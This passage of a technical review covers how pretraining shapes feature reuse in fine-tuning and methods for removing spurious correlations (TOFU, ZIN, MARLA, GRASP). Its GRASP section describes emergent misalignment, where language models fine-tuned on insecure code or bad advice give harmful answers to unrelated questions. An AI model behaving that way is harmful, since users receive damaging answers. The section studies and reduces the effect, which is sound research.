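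Experiments with other networks support the general idea that existing features have an advantage. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence from how easily a simple classifier could extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contained. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a similar result by Hermann and Lampinen, who found that when two image features predicted the label equally well, networks usually favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. Some networks even relied on a less predictive feature because its relation to the label was linear.

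### The trade-off between sparsity and reuse

Lippl and Lindsey describe each cost with two numbers, its ℓ-order and its feature dependence. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the cost rises when b rises by 1%. At an ℓ-order of 2, replacing one feature with two half-sized ones halves the cost, so training spreads the coefficients over many features. At an ℓ-order of 1, splitting a feature does not change the cost, and training tends towards a sparse solution, one that uses few features. Feature dependence is the percentage change in cost when a rises by 1%. It is −1 if doubling the source coefficient halves the cost, and 0 if the source coefficient does not affect the cost.

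For all three costs,

ℓ-order + feature dependence = 1.

Doubling both a and b doubles the penalty, so a stronger preference for few features always comes with a weaker preference for source features. Frozen transfer has an ℓ-order of 2 and a dependence of −1 for every feature. For fine-tuning and multi-task learning, both quantities vary with the source coefficient, and the table gives their values at b = 1.

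| Source coefficient a | Fine-tuned, ℓ-order | Fine-tuned, dependence | Joint, ℓ-order | Joint, dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | −0.89 | 1.71 | −0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | −0.43 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.23 | −0.23 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

At a = 0.1, fine-tuning has a substantial preference for source features and a preference for using few of them. Lippl and Lindsey call this nested feature selection, because the target classifier tends to use a small subset of the source features. In joint training, both preferences are strong over a much narrower range of coefficients.

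One experiment used 1,000 input features, of which the source task used 40 and the target task used some of those 40. When the source and target coefficients had similar sizes, neither fine-tuning nor joint training needed much less data for a target task with fewer features. Fine-tuning did benefit when all the weights were multiplied by a factor below 1 between the two training stages, a step called weight rescaling.

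The first-layer weight is √|a|, so halving it has the same effect as dividing a by four. Dividing every source coefficient by ten would raise the fine-tuning penalty from 0.93 to 4.19 for the relied-on feature and from 8.62 to 13.2 for the neglected feature, reducing the ratio between them from about 9 to about 3.

For a network with a spurious source feature, rescaling should therefore make it easier to learn a neglected core feature from the target data. It would equally weaken a good source model's preference for core features. Selecting a small subset of features could also remove a spurious feature that the target task does not need, but it may well keep one that predicts the labels in the target data.

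### Initial weights and the old head

These results assume that source training starts from tiny weights, so a feature with a source coefficient of zero all but vanishes from the extractor. Real networks often keep such features, as the digit experiments showed with colour. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extend the analysis to larger initial weights. With the new head starting at zero, their formula amounts to replacing |a| in the fine-tuning cost with

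A = (1 + λ) · (c + √(c² + a²)),

where c is the overall scale of the initial weights. The number λ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if the first layer starts smaller than the head.

With λ = 0 and c = 0.001, A is about 1 for a feature with a source coefficient of 1 and 0.002 for one that source training ignored. With c = 1, A is 2.41 and 2.00 respectively, so source training hardly affects which features fine-tuning uses. Moving λ towards −1 shrinks A for every feature, much like weight rescaling.

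The exact trade-off also becomes a range, with the sum of ℓ-order and feature dependence anywhere from 1 to 2, and poorly chosen initial weights can remove both the preference for sparsity and the preference for reusing source features. In the theory, strong reuse is best when the two tasks need the same features, a preference for sparsity that ignores the source is best when they share none, and a mixture is best when the target needs a subset of the source features. If the source data are too scarce to identify the right features, a smaller first layer can help even when the tasks overlap fully, because fine-tuning can then correct the source features more easily.

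Both analyses reset the network's output to zero before fine-tuning. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, instead keep the whole source predictor, including its head, as a developer might when the source and target labels are the same. When the two layers start almost equal in size, the main part of the cost becomes

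- |b| for a feature the source predictor did not use,
- 0 for a feature it used, if b keeps the same sign,
- 2|b| for a feature it used, if b has the opposite sign.

Reusing a spurious feature from the source therefore adds no penalty as long as its coefficient keeps the same sign, and the size of its source coefficient no longer matters much. If the sign reverses in the target data, using the feature correctly carries twice the penalty of learning a new one.

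The target data can still remove an inherited feature. Without label noise, Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning finds exactly the right coefficients if the number of examples is at least a constant times

s + f + m · ln d,

plus a small term for the desired certainty. Here s is the number of features the target task needs, f the number of useless inherited ones, m the number of needed features that are missing or have the wrong sign, and d the total number of features. With noisy labels, their guarantee is weaker. Stopping at the right time prevents new useless features from entering, but inherited ones may remain. A regression with an explicit penalty on all coefficients, including a smaller one on inherited features, can remove them.

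The proofs assume that the input features are independent of one another, so they cover features that are irrelevant to the target task but not a spurious feature that correlates with the core feature throughout the target data.

### Similar features in ReLU networks

In a diagonal network, two tasks either share a feature or do not. A ReLU network, whose hidden neurons output zero for negative inputs, can also adapt a source feature by changing the direction of a neuron's weights. This ability changes the ranking of fine-tuning and joint training.

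For these networks, Lippl and Lindsey measure the cost of fine-tuning by the sum of squared changes in the weights. Suppose a neuron had a coefficient of 1 on the source task, the target task also needs a coefficient of 1, and the new head starts at zero. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the source and target directions. The cost is then the smallest value of

1/u² + u² + 1 − 2uρ

over positive u, the length of the neuron's new first-layer weights. It is 0.67 when the directions are identical and 0.94 when ρ is 0.9. Building the feature from a neuron with almost no weight would cost 2.

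Joint training adds a penalty of 0.83 if both tasks need exactly the same direction. If the directions differ even slightly, it needs separate neurons, so the target feature incurs the full penalty of 2. Fine-tuning is therefore much better at reusing similar features, while joint training biases the target task more strongly towards features that are exactly the same in both tasks.

The experiments agreed. With feature directions at ρ = 0.9, fine-tuning generalised better than training on the target task alone, while joint training beat target-only training only when target examples were scarce. With identical features and few examples, joint training did better than fine-tuning. Frozen transfer did best when both tasks used the same six features, but it did worse than fine-tuning and joint training when the target task also needed new ones.

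Adapting a similar feature is worthwhile only if the target coefficient is large enough. At a target coefficient of 0.1, reusing a feature with ρ = 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.20, the same as building a new one, while reusing an identical feature incurs only 0.01. Fine-tuning from similar but not identical features also stopped helping in the experiments when the target coefficients were much smaller than the source coefficients.

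A spurious source feature may therefore affect the target task even if the shortcut there is not identical, such as a slightly different kind of background. Fine-tuning could adapt the existing detector for that feature more easily than it could learn a neglected core feature. This is again an inference, since the experiments used artificial features that were all relevant to one of the tasks.

### Tests on images

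To test the theory on deeper networks, Lippl and Lindsey used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They chose two classes at random as the target task and used the other 98 as the source task. With a ResNet-18, both fine-tuning and joint training were more accurate than training on the target task alone. Shrinking the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy further. Lippl and Lindsey also fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and on STL-10, another photograph dataset. Halving the weights first helped by varying amounts.

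The features of a deep network could not be listed, so the test for nested feature selection was indirect. If fine-tuning selects a subset of the source features, the network's internal representation should vary along fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and nearly all of those dimensions should have been present before it. The ResNet showed this pattern only with shrunken weights.

A vision transformer behaved differently. Fine-tuning helped, joint training gave no similar benefit, and rescaling its weights up or down reduced accuracy. The transformer already showed signs of nested feature selection without rescaling, which would explain why shrinking the weights did not help. The theory does not predict the right scale for each architecture, so a developer would have to find it by experiment.

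Anguita and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment with 50 random choices of the two target classes. Starting source training with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved fine-tuning, as did a smaller head before fine-tuning when the number of target examples was moderate. Larger initial weights throughout the network made fine-tuning worse. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers also helped with another optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the classes and with photographs of house numbers as the target. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, smaller initial embeddings generally helped too.

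All these experiments measured overall accuracy or error, and none controlled which features predicted the labels. They support the claim that the scale of the weights affects how networks reuse features, but they do not show whether rescaling reduces reliance on a shortcut.

### When does transfer beat training from scratch?

A preference for source features helps only if the target task needs them. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, calculate how much overlap is necessary in a deep linear network. The correct source and target predictors are two directions of length 1, separated by an angle θ. Source data are unlimited, and r is the number of target examples divided by the number of input dimensions. Without label noise and with r below 1, the average squared errors in large networks are

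- from scratch: 1 − r,
- frozen: 1 − cos²θ,
- fine-tuned: (1 − r)(2 − 2 cos θ).

Target training can correct a predictor only within the span of the target inputs, so a share 1 − r of the initial squared error remains. Training from scratch starts near zero, at a squared distance of 1 from the correct predictor. Fine-tuning starts from the source predictor, at a squared distance of 2 − 2 cos θ. Fine-tuning therefore does better than training from scratch if cos θ is above 0.5, and worse if it is below.

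The frozen extractor's error has a different cause. Training on the source task from very small initial weights collapses the extractor to a single direction, so the frozen model cannot fit the part of the target function outside that direction, however much target data it has.

| Overlap, cos θ | Target data, r | From scratch | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
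| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

Frozen transfer beats training from scratch when r is below cos²θ, so it can help with very few examples even when fine-tuning does harm. Tahir and colleagues found a similar boundary in simulations with two-layer ReLU networks. Once there are more target examples than dimensions, fine-tuning and training from scratch reach the same solution. With noisy labels, unregularised training from scratch becomes extremely inaccurate when r is close to 1, so frozen transfer can do better even if its feature is useless.

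Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, reach a more favourable conclusion about frozen transfer, which they call fine-tuning. In their linear model, source training strengthens the source direction by an amount χ but keeps all the other directions. With unlimited source data, the frozen error simplifies to

(1 − r) · [1 − cos²θ + cos²θ / (1 + χr)²].

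This error is never above 1 − r, the error of training from scratch. For cos θ = 0.4, r = 0.8 and χ = 10, it is 0.17, compared with 0.84 for the collapsed extractor in the table. The two theories agree when source training is so strong that only the source direction remains. A frozen extractor is therefore safer if source training has kept the features that the source task did not need, although some of them may be spurious for the target.

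This guarantee is weaker when source data are limited, because the extractor also strengthens a random direction that reflects chance patterns in the source sample. Frozen transfer can then do worse than training from scratch. In the extreme case, with half as many source examples as dimensions and a random direction unrelated to the target, the error is 1 − 0.5 cos²θ. Even if the source and target tasks are identical, the error stays at 0.5 no matter how much target data there is.

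For networks that also learn features on the target task, Lauditi and colleagues give equations that must be solved numerically, but no simple boundary. In their CIFAR-10 test, training on 10,000 images of two classes lowered the error on two other classes with only 200 images. Pretraining on a complicated polynomial did not help with a simpler one, because the network started with components that the simpler task did not need.

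These calculations average the error over inputs whose features are uncorrelated, so they leave out the misleading correlations that produce shortcuts. The average can also hide a large error in one group, as it did on Waterbirds. Suppose the target depends only on a core feature c, and the frozen source direction is 0.8c + 0.6s, where s is spurious and both features are +1 or −1. Its overlap with the target is 0.8, and the best frozen predictor on balanced data is 0.64c + 0.48s. The squared error is 0.01 when the two features agree and 0.71 when they conflict, which average to the 0.36 in the table.

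Average accuracy can also understate an improvement. In the *BiasFlow* experiment on smiling, the added regulariser raised worst-group accuracy by 5.6 points but overall accuracy by only 2.0 points, from 80.4% to 82.4%.

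## What must be added for transfer to raise worst-group accuracy?

To raise worst-group accuracy reliably, a training method needs information about which predictive features are spurious. Biased target data lacks this information because its core and spurious features both predict the label.

Bao and colleagues' method, TOFU, takes the missing information from the source task. It learns to recognise the spurious feature in the source data and uses that feature to divide the target data into groups, instead of transferring an extractor. Other remedies rely on group labels, new target data or an assumption about how spurious features behave.

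### Why labels alone are not enough

Colour is a core feature when the task is naming colours, even though it is spurious for naming digits. If every 3 is red and every 8 is green, both tasks split the training images into the same two classes, and nothing in the images or labels shows how to classify a green 3.

The problem remains when the correlation is imperfect. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) constructs two processes that produce identical data once their environments are mixed. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

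| Process | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is core | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is core | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour is core | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour is core | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In both processes, shape and colour are independent given the label, so the mixed data match in every respect. Comparing the environments reveals which feature is stable, but more data from the mixture would not. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever spurious features correlate with the label in the mixed data, another process could have produced the same data with some of those features as core.

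They also trained networks on both versions. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10% of examples. IRM is given the true environments and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. LfF and EIIL are designed to work without being given environments. LfF gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong, while EIIL uses a biased model to infer the environments.

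| Method | Receives environments | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL's success on the usual version of this benchmark therefore depends on the assumption that the biased model relies on the spurious feature, which happens to be true there. When colour is the core feature, the same assumption makes EIIL discard colour.

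*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar example with graphs. The core part of each graph has an error rate of 0.2 in both environments, while the spurious part has an error rate of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. Mixing the environments gives both parts a rate of 0.2, so they predict the label equally well. Two methods that infer environments did worse than average-loss training here.

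### How TOFU works

TOFU needs a source task with at least two environments and a target task that shares its spurious feature. The target data can come from a single biased environment without group labels. The method has five steps:

1. Train a separate classifier on each source environment.
2. Run each classifier on the other environment and separate its correct predictions from its mistakes.
3. Within each label, train a network φ_z to place examples with the same outcome close together and examples with different outcomes far apart.
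4. Apply φ_z to the target data and cluster the examples of each label.
5. Train a target classifier with group DRO, treating the clusters as groups.

The first two steps are the same as in PI, the algorithm that protected the source models in Bao and colleagues' comparison. The third step uses a triplet loss, which compares three batches of examples. The first two batches have the same outcome and the third has the other one. If z̄₁, z̄₂ and z̄₃ are the average outputs of φ_z for these batches, the loss is

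max(0, δ + ‖z̄₁ − z̄₂‖² − ‖z̄₁ − z̄₃‖²).

The loss is zero when the squared distance from the first batch to the third exceeds the squared distance from the first to the second by at least δ.

On the bird tasks, for example, a source classifier that relies on the background will mostly misclassify seabirds photographed on land. Training φ_z to separate these from correctly classified seabirds makes it distinguish land from water. Clustering the target waterfowl with φ_z should then divide them by background, and clustering the other birds the same way produces approximately the four true groups. Group DRO does not require identifying which cluster contains the rare examples, since it raises the weight of whichever cluster has the highest loss.

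### Why the comparisons stay within a label

The earlier example of PI shows why the third step compares only examples with the same label. A core feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, and a classifier from the first environment copied a spurious feature that was right 90% of the time in the second. With labels and features coded as +1 or −1, the second environment contains four kinds of example:

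| Label | Prediction | Spurious feature | Average core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Right | +1 | 0.6 |
| +1 | Wrong | −1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | Right | −1 | −0.6 |
| −1 | Wrong | +1 | −0.6 |

Within either label, correct predictions and mistakes differ only in the spurious feature. But a correct example with label +1 and a mistake with label −1 have the same spurious feature and different core features, so training φ_z on such pairs would teach it the wrong feature. Pooling the two labels is no better, because both features then average zero among the correct predictions and among the mistakes.

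Bao and colleagues' theorem covers this comparison more generally. Consider two batches of correct predictions and one batch of mistakes, all with the same label and from the same environment. If Z̄₁, Z̄₂ and Z̄₃ are the average values of the spurious feature in these batches, then for large enough batches,

‖Z̄₁ − Z̄₂‖ < ‖Z̄₁ − Z̄₃‖

almost surely. The two correct batches come from the same distribution, so the difference between their averages shrinks towards zero as they grow. The difference from the mistakes does not shrink, because the classifier's errors depend on the spurious feature.

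The proof builds on PI's assumptions that the core feature has the same relation to the label in both environments, that the spurious feature's relation differs, and that each classifier has accurately learned the relations in its own environment. Real classifiers also make mistakes because a bird is blurred or a digit is badly written, so the clusters may partly separate easy examples from hard ones.

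### Results with one source and with several

TOFU averages 79.3% over the twelve pairs of tasks, 0.3 points below the oracle. It must have avoided the transfer methods' failure on digits, because scores as low as theirs on those two pairs alone would have lowered its average by about 9 points.

On CelebA, with eyeglasses as the source task and blond hair as the target, TOFU reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 66.8% for the best fine-tuned model. The difference in selection rules described earlier may explain part of this gap.

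These experiments suit TOFU because the source and target tasks share a known spurious feature. But a single source may reveal only some of the features that matter for a new task. To test this, Bao and colleagues used three source tasks with pairs of digits, each biased by a different pair of colours: red and blue, red and green, or blue and green. The target classifier had to ignore colour altogether.

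TOFU scored between 49.8% and 57.8% when it learned φ_z from one source, and 72.3% when it learned φ_z from all three together. If a source has only red and blue digits, φ_z is not trained to distinguish green, so its clusters can mix colours that group DRO would need to keep apart.

No other research group appears to have published a test of TOFU, so the evidence for it comes from its developers.

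### What the source environments must provide

If the source and target have different spurious features, TOFU's clusters are unrelated to the target's shortcut. Suppose the source classifiers rely on the background but the target classifier can use a watermark. Clusters based on the background may each contain the same mixture of watermarked and unmarked images. The watermark then helps classification in every cluster, so group DRO does not discourage the target classifier from using it.

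The environments must also differ enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference by a number γ. In their simplest case, γ is the largest difference between two environments in the average value of any spurious feature. If γ is zero, the core features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. Otherwise, in a linear model with normally distributed inputs, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

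k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of core dimensions and E the number of environments. Doubling the difference cuts the requirement to a quarter, while doubling the number of environments only halves it. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

This result also requires the environments to vary in every spurious direction. Environments can differ greatly in one feature but hardly at all in another, which is consistent with TOFU improving when its sources had different colour pairs.

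Even with enough data, the core direction may be hard to compute. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with two environments in which an exhaustive search would find it from a reasonable number of examples, but any efficient algorithm for finding it would also solve another problem that they assume to be hard. This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that methods such as TOFU will fail on ordinary images.

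### Group labels from another task

Sometimes the source data have group labels but the target data do not. Aguirre and Dredze (2023), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, address this with joint training. They add a fairness penalty to the auxiliary task, where the demographic groups are known, and expect the shared extractor to become fairer for the target task too. The objective is

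L_target + L_aux + λ · max(0, ε_aux − ε₀),

where ε_aux measures unfairness on the auxiliary task and ε₀ is the tolerated level, which they set to zero.

The measure compares the probability of each prediction between groups with the same true label. The ratio of these probabilities must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so an ε of zero means they are identical. If a yes-or-no classifier is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another, its error rates of 10% and 20% differ by a factor of 2, so ε is at least ln 2, or about 0.69.

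Aguirre and Dredze tested the method on hospital notes, online reviews and social media posts. The two tasks in the hospital data were predicting death in hospital and identifying medical conditions. They found that the penalty could transfer fairness between tasks. It could also combine group labels from different datasets, such as age from one and gender from another, to improve fairness for groups defined by both.

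The target head can still use any group information that remains in the extractor, as happened with colour in Bao and colleagues' jointly trained digit models. Equal error rates also do not guarantee high worst-group accuracy.

Another option is to learn to recognise the group attribute from other data. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) trains a network to predict gender and uses it to make an occupation classifier less dependent on gender. Training the gender network on a different but similar dataset, rather than on the occupation data, reduced accuracy and fairness on average by no more than the variation between runs. Like TOFU, this method transfers information about the spurious feature, but it requires someone to name and label that feature in advance.

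### What other remedies require

The table summarises the information that each approach needs and the main condition for its success.

| Information | How the method uses it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels for the target training data | Group DRO reduces the loss of the worst group | The labels cover every group that matters |
| A small group-balanced target set | Training refits the head on a frozen extractor | The extractor encodes the core feature well |
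| Target data that contradict the shortcut | Fine-tuning corrects the whole network | There are enough varied counterexamples |
| Environments in a source task | TOFU finds the groups in the target data | The tasks share the spurious feature |
| Side information, such as time or place | ZIN infers environments | The spurious correlation varies with it |
| No information about groups | The method infers the shortcut from a model's errors, features or updates | The shortcut has the assumed pattern |

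Refitting the head on a balanced set and fine-tuning on a small debiased set both gave large gains in the experiments described earlier. However, Salman and colleagues found that training only a new head may not fully remove a planted bias, even when the training data contradicts it.

Side information is often cheaper than group labels. Satellite images usually come with coordinates, for example, and many records have dates. ZIN uses this information to divide the data into environments while it trains the classifier. The classifier minimises the following objective, while the division into environments and the separate heads hₖ are chosen to maximise it:

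L(h ∘ φ) + λ Σₖ [Lₖ(h ∘ φ) − Lₖ(hₖ ∘ φ)].

Here Lₖ is the loss in inferred environment k, h is the shared head and hₖ is a head fitted to that environment alone. If φ encodes a feature whose relation to the label varies across environments, the separate heads can reach a lower loss than the shared one, which increases the penalty. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, ZIN did about as well as IRM with the true environments.

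*Let Samples Speak* (2025) instead assumes that a model becomes biased only when the spurious features are stronger than the core ones. It looks for examples whose features are unusually dispersed and uses them to remove the spurious part of the representation. Regularised joint training also needs no group labels, but it helps only if reconstruction favours the core feature. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that methods without group labels must make some assumption of this kind.

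### Hidden uses of group labels

Many methods described as free of group labels still use them for validation. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples JTT, which trains a second model with more weight on the first model's mistakes, and AFR, which refits the head with more weight on poorly classified examples. Neither needs group labels in the training data, but researchers usually tune both on validation data with group labels.

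An incomplete list of groups can also do harm. Suppose two classifiers have these error rates on three groups of equal size:

| Classifier | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 15% | 15% | 40% |

Average-loss training would choose the first classifier. Group DRO with labels only for A and B would choose the second, because it lowers the higher of their two error rates from 20% to 15%. The error on C then rises from 10% to 40%.

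Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any complete list of two or more groups contains at least one whose omission from group DRO means that either average-loss training already solves the incomplete problem or some solution to that problem is worse for the omitted group. The same risk applies to TOFU if its source task reveals only some of the target's spurious features.

Their own method, MARLA, starts from an ordinary trained network and a held-out part of the training data. If the network gives the correct label of example i a probability of pᵢ, the example receives a weight proportional to

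exp(γ(1 − pᵢ)),

where γ is a chosen constant, unrelated to the one above. With γ = 4, an example with a probability of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with 0.9. MARLA finds the directions in which the weighted features vary most and adds a correction to the classifier's scores that can use only those directions. The extractor and the original head stay fixed.

Without group labels at any stage, MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It improved on average-loss training by 6.1 points on intensive-care records and by 0.9 points on records of heart patients, where JTT and AFR did substantially worse than average-loss training. Each experiment used a single task, so the results show what correcting a frozen network can achieve but not whether it would work after a change of task.

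### Removing a correlation during fine-tuning

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for language models that needs neither group labels nor environments. It addresses bias in the target data. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code written as if by a malicious programmer can learn the malicious character along with the coding task and then give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

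Their method, GRASP, uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small update ΔW for each of many weight matrices. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. For each matrix, it then finds the strongest single component of ΔW, given by an output direction u and an input direction v. Finally, it discards the updates and fine-tunes again from the beginning, replacing every gradient g with

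g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ,

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the gradient lies along that component. The second run can still learn the task, but it cannot add to the component identified in the first.

The strongest component matches the spurious one only under certain assumptions. The spurious part of the gradient must point in a consistent direction and be much larger than the task's part, while the task's part must be spread over many directions. If the average spurious gradient has size a, the average task gradient has size m, and the task is spread over r directions, the match is at least

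1 − 2m/(a√r),

minus an error that shrinks with more data. A perfect match is 1. If the task gradient is a fifth as large as the spurious one and covers 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on insecure code, bad medical advice and politically right-leaning financial posts. In the first two tests, they measured the unwanted effect as the share of coherent answers to general questions that were harmful. In the third, they measured it as the estimated probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics. The task scores use a different scale in each test.

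| Fine-tuning data | Effect, ordinary fine-tuning | Effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning finance posts | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

Before fine-tuning, the probability of a right-leaning answer was 33.6%, so GRASP removed a little over half of the increase. The original model scored 1.69 on financial content. GRASP therefore preserved more of the model's ability than ordinary fine-tuning did, but neither version improved on the original.

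On insecure code, a version of the method that found the direction from labelled answers reduced harmful answers to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but the rate rose to 3.3% after two. With GRASP, harmful answers stayed at zero after two and three passes. Earlier methods that remove the unwanted concept from the model's internal activations left 0.5% and 2.4% of answers harmful, with task scores of 84.8% and 87.3%.

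Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that it is better to block new reliance on a feature than to delete the feature, because the feature may have legitimate uses. *BiasFlow* may be an example. Its regulariser lowered worst-group accuracy when combined with three of the debiasing methods, possibly because some of the gender-related features it suppresses help to recognise smiling.

Lin and colleagues' theorem still applies to GRASP, because GRASP assumes that the largest consistent change is the spurious one. On a simple task with a weak shortcut, the largest change could be the task itself. GRASP's guarantee would not apply then, but the algorithm would still block the strongest component it found. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the component before deciding whether to remove it. Their tests measured unwanted behaviour outside the task rather than accuracy on groups within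 it, so it is unknown whether GRASP would raise worst-group accuracy on a dataset such as CivilComments.

### Changing the training objective

The training objective used to adapt a language model might also affect how easily the model picks up shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three objectives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in each pair, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on answers marked individually as good or bad.

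They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets with planted patterns, such as correct answers that contained an unnecessary date or that all lay between 1 and 5. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data, and the test questions covered a wider range. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three models.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
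|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Maths, certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Questions on a text, certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a text, a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a text, answer found late | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a text, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
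| Instructions, tiny vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

SFT and KTO scored below 1% on the two remaining instruction tasks, and DPO scored at most 13.3%, so these results provide little evidence about shortcuts.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no objective is best everywhere, since DPO and KTO did better on maths and SFT did better on most questions about a text. But most of these differences were already present when the pattern affected only 10% of the data, so the change in performance as that share rises to 90% is a better measure of sensitivity. By that measure DPO was the most stable, changing by at most 3 points on each of the nine datasets, while SFT's changes ranged from a gain of 10.5 points to a loss of 35.7.

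DPO's stability may come from the training settings as much as from its objective. SFT used a learning rate almost seven times as high as DPO's, so it may have changed the models more. A model that changes little will pick up less of a planted pattern but also learn less from the rest of the data. None of the three objectives contains information about which pattern is spurious.
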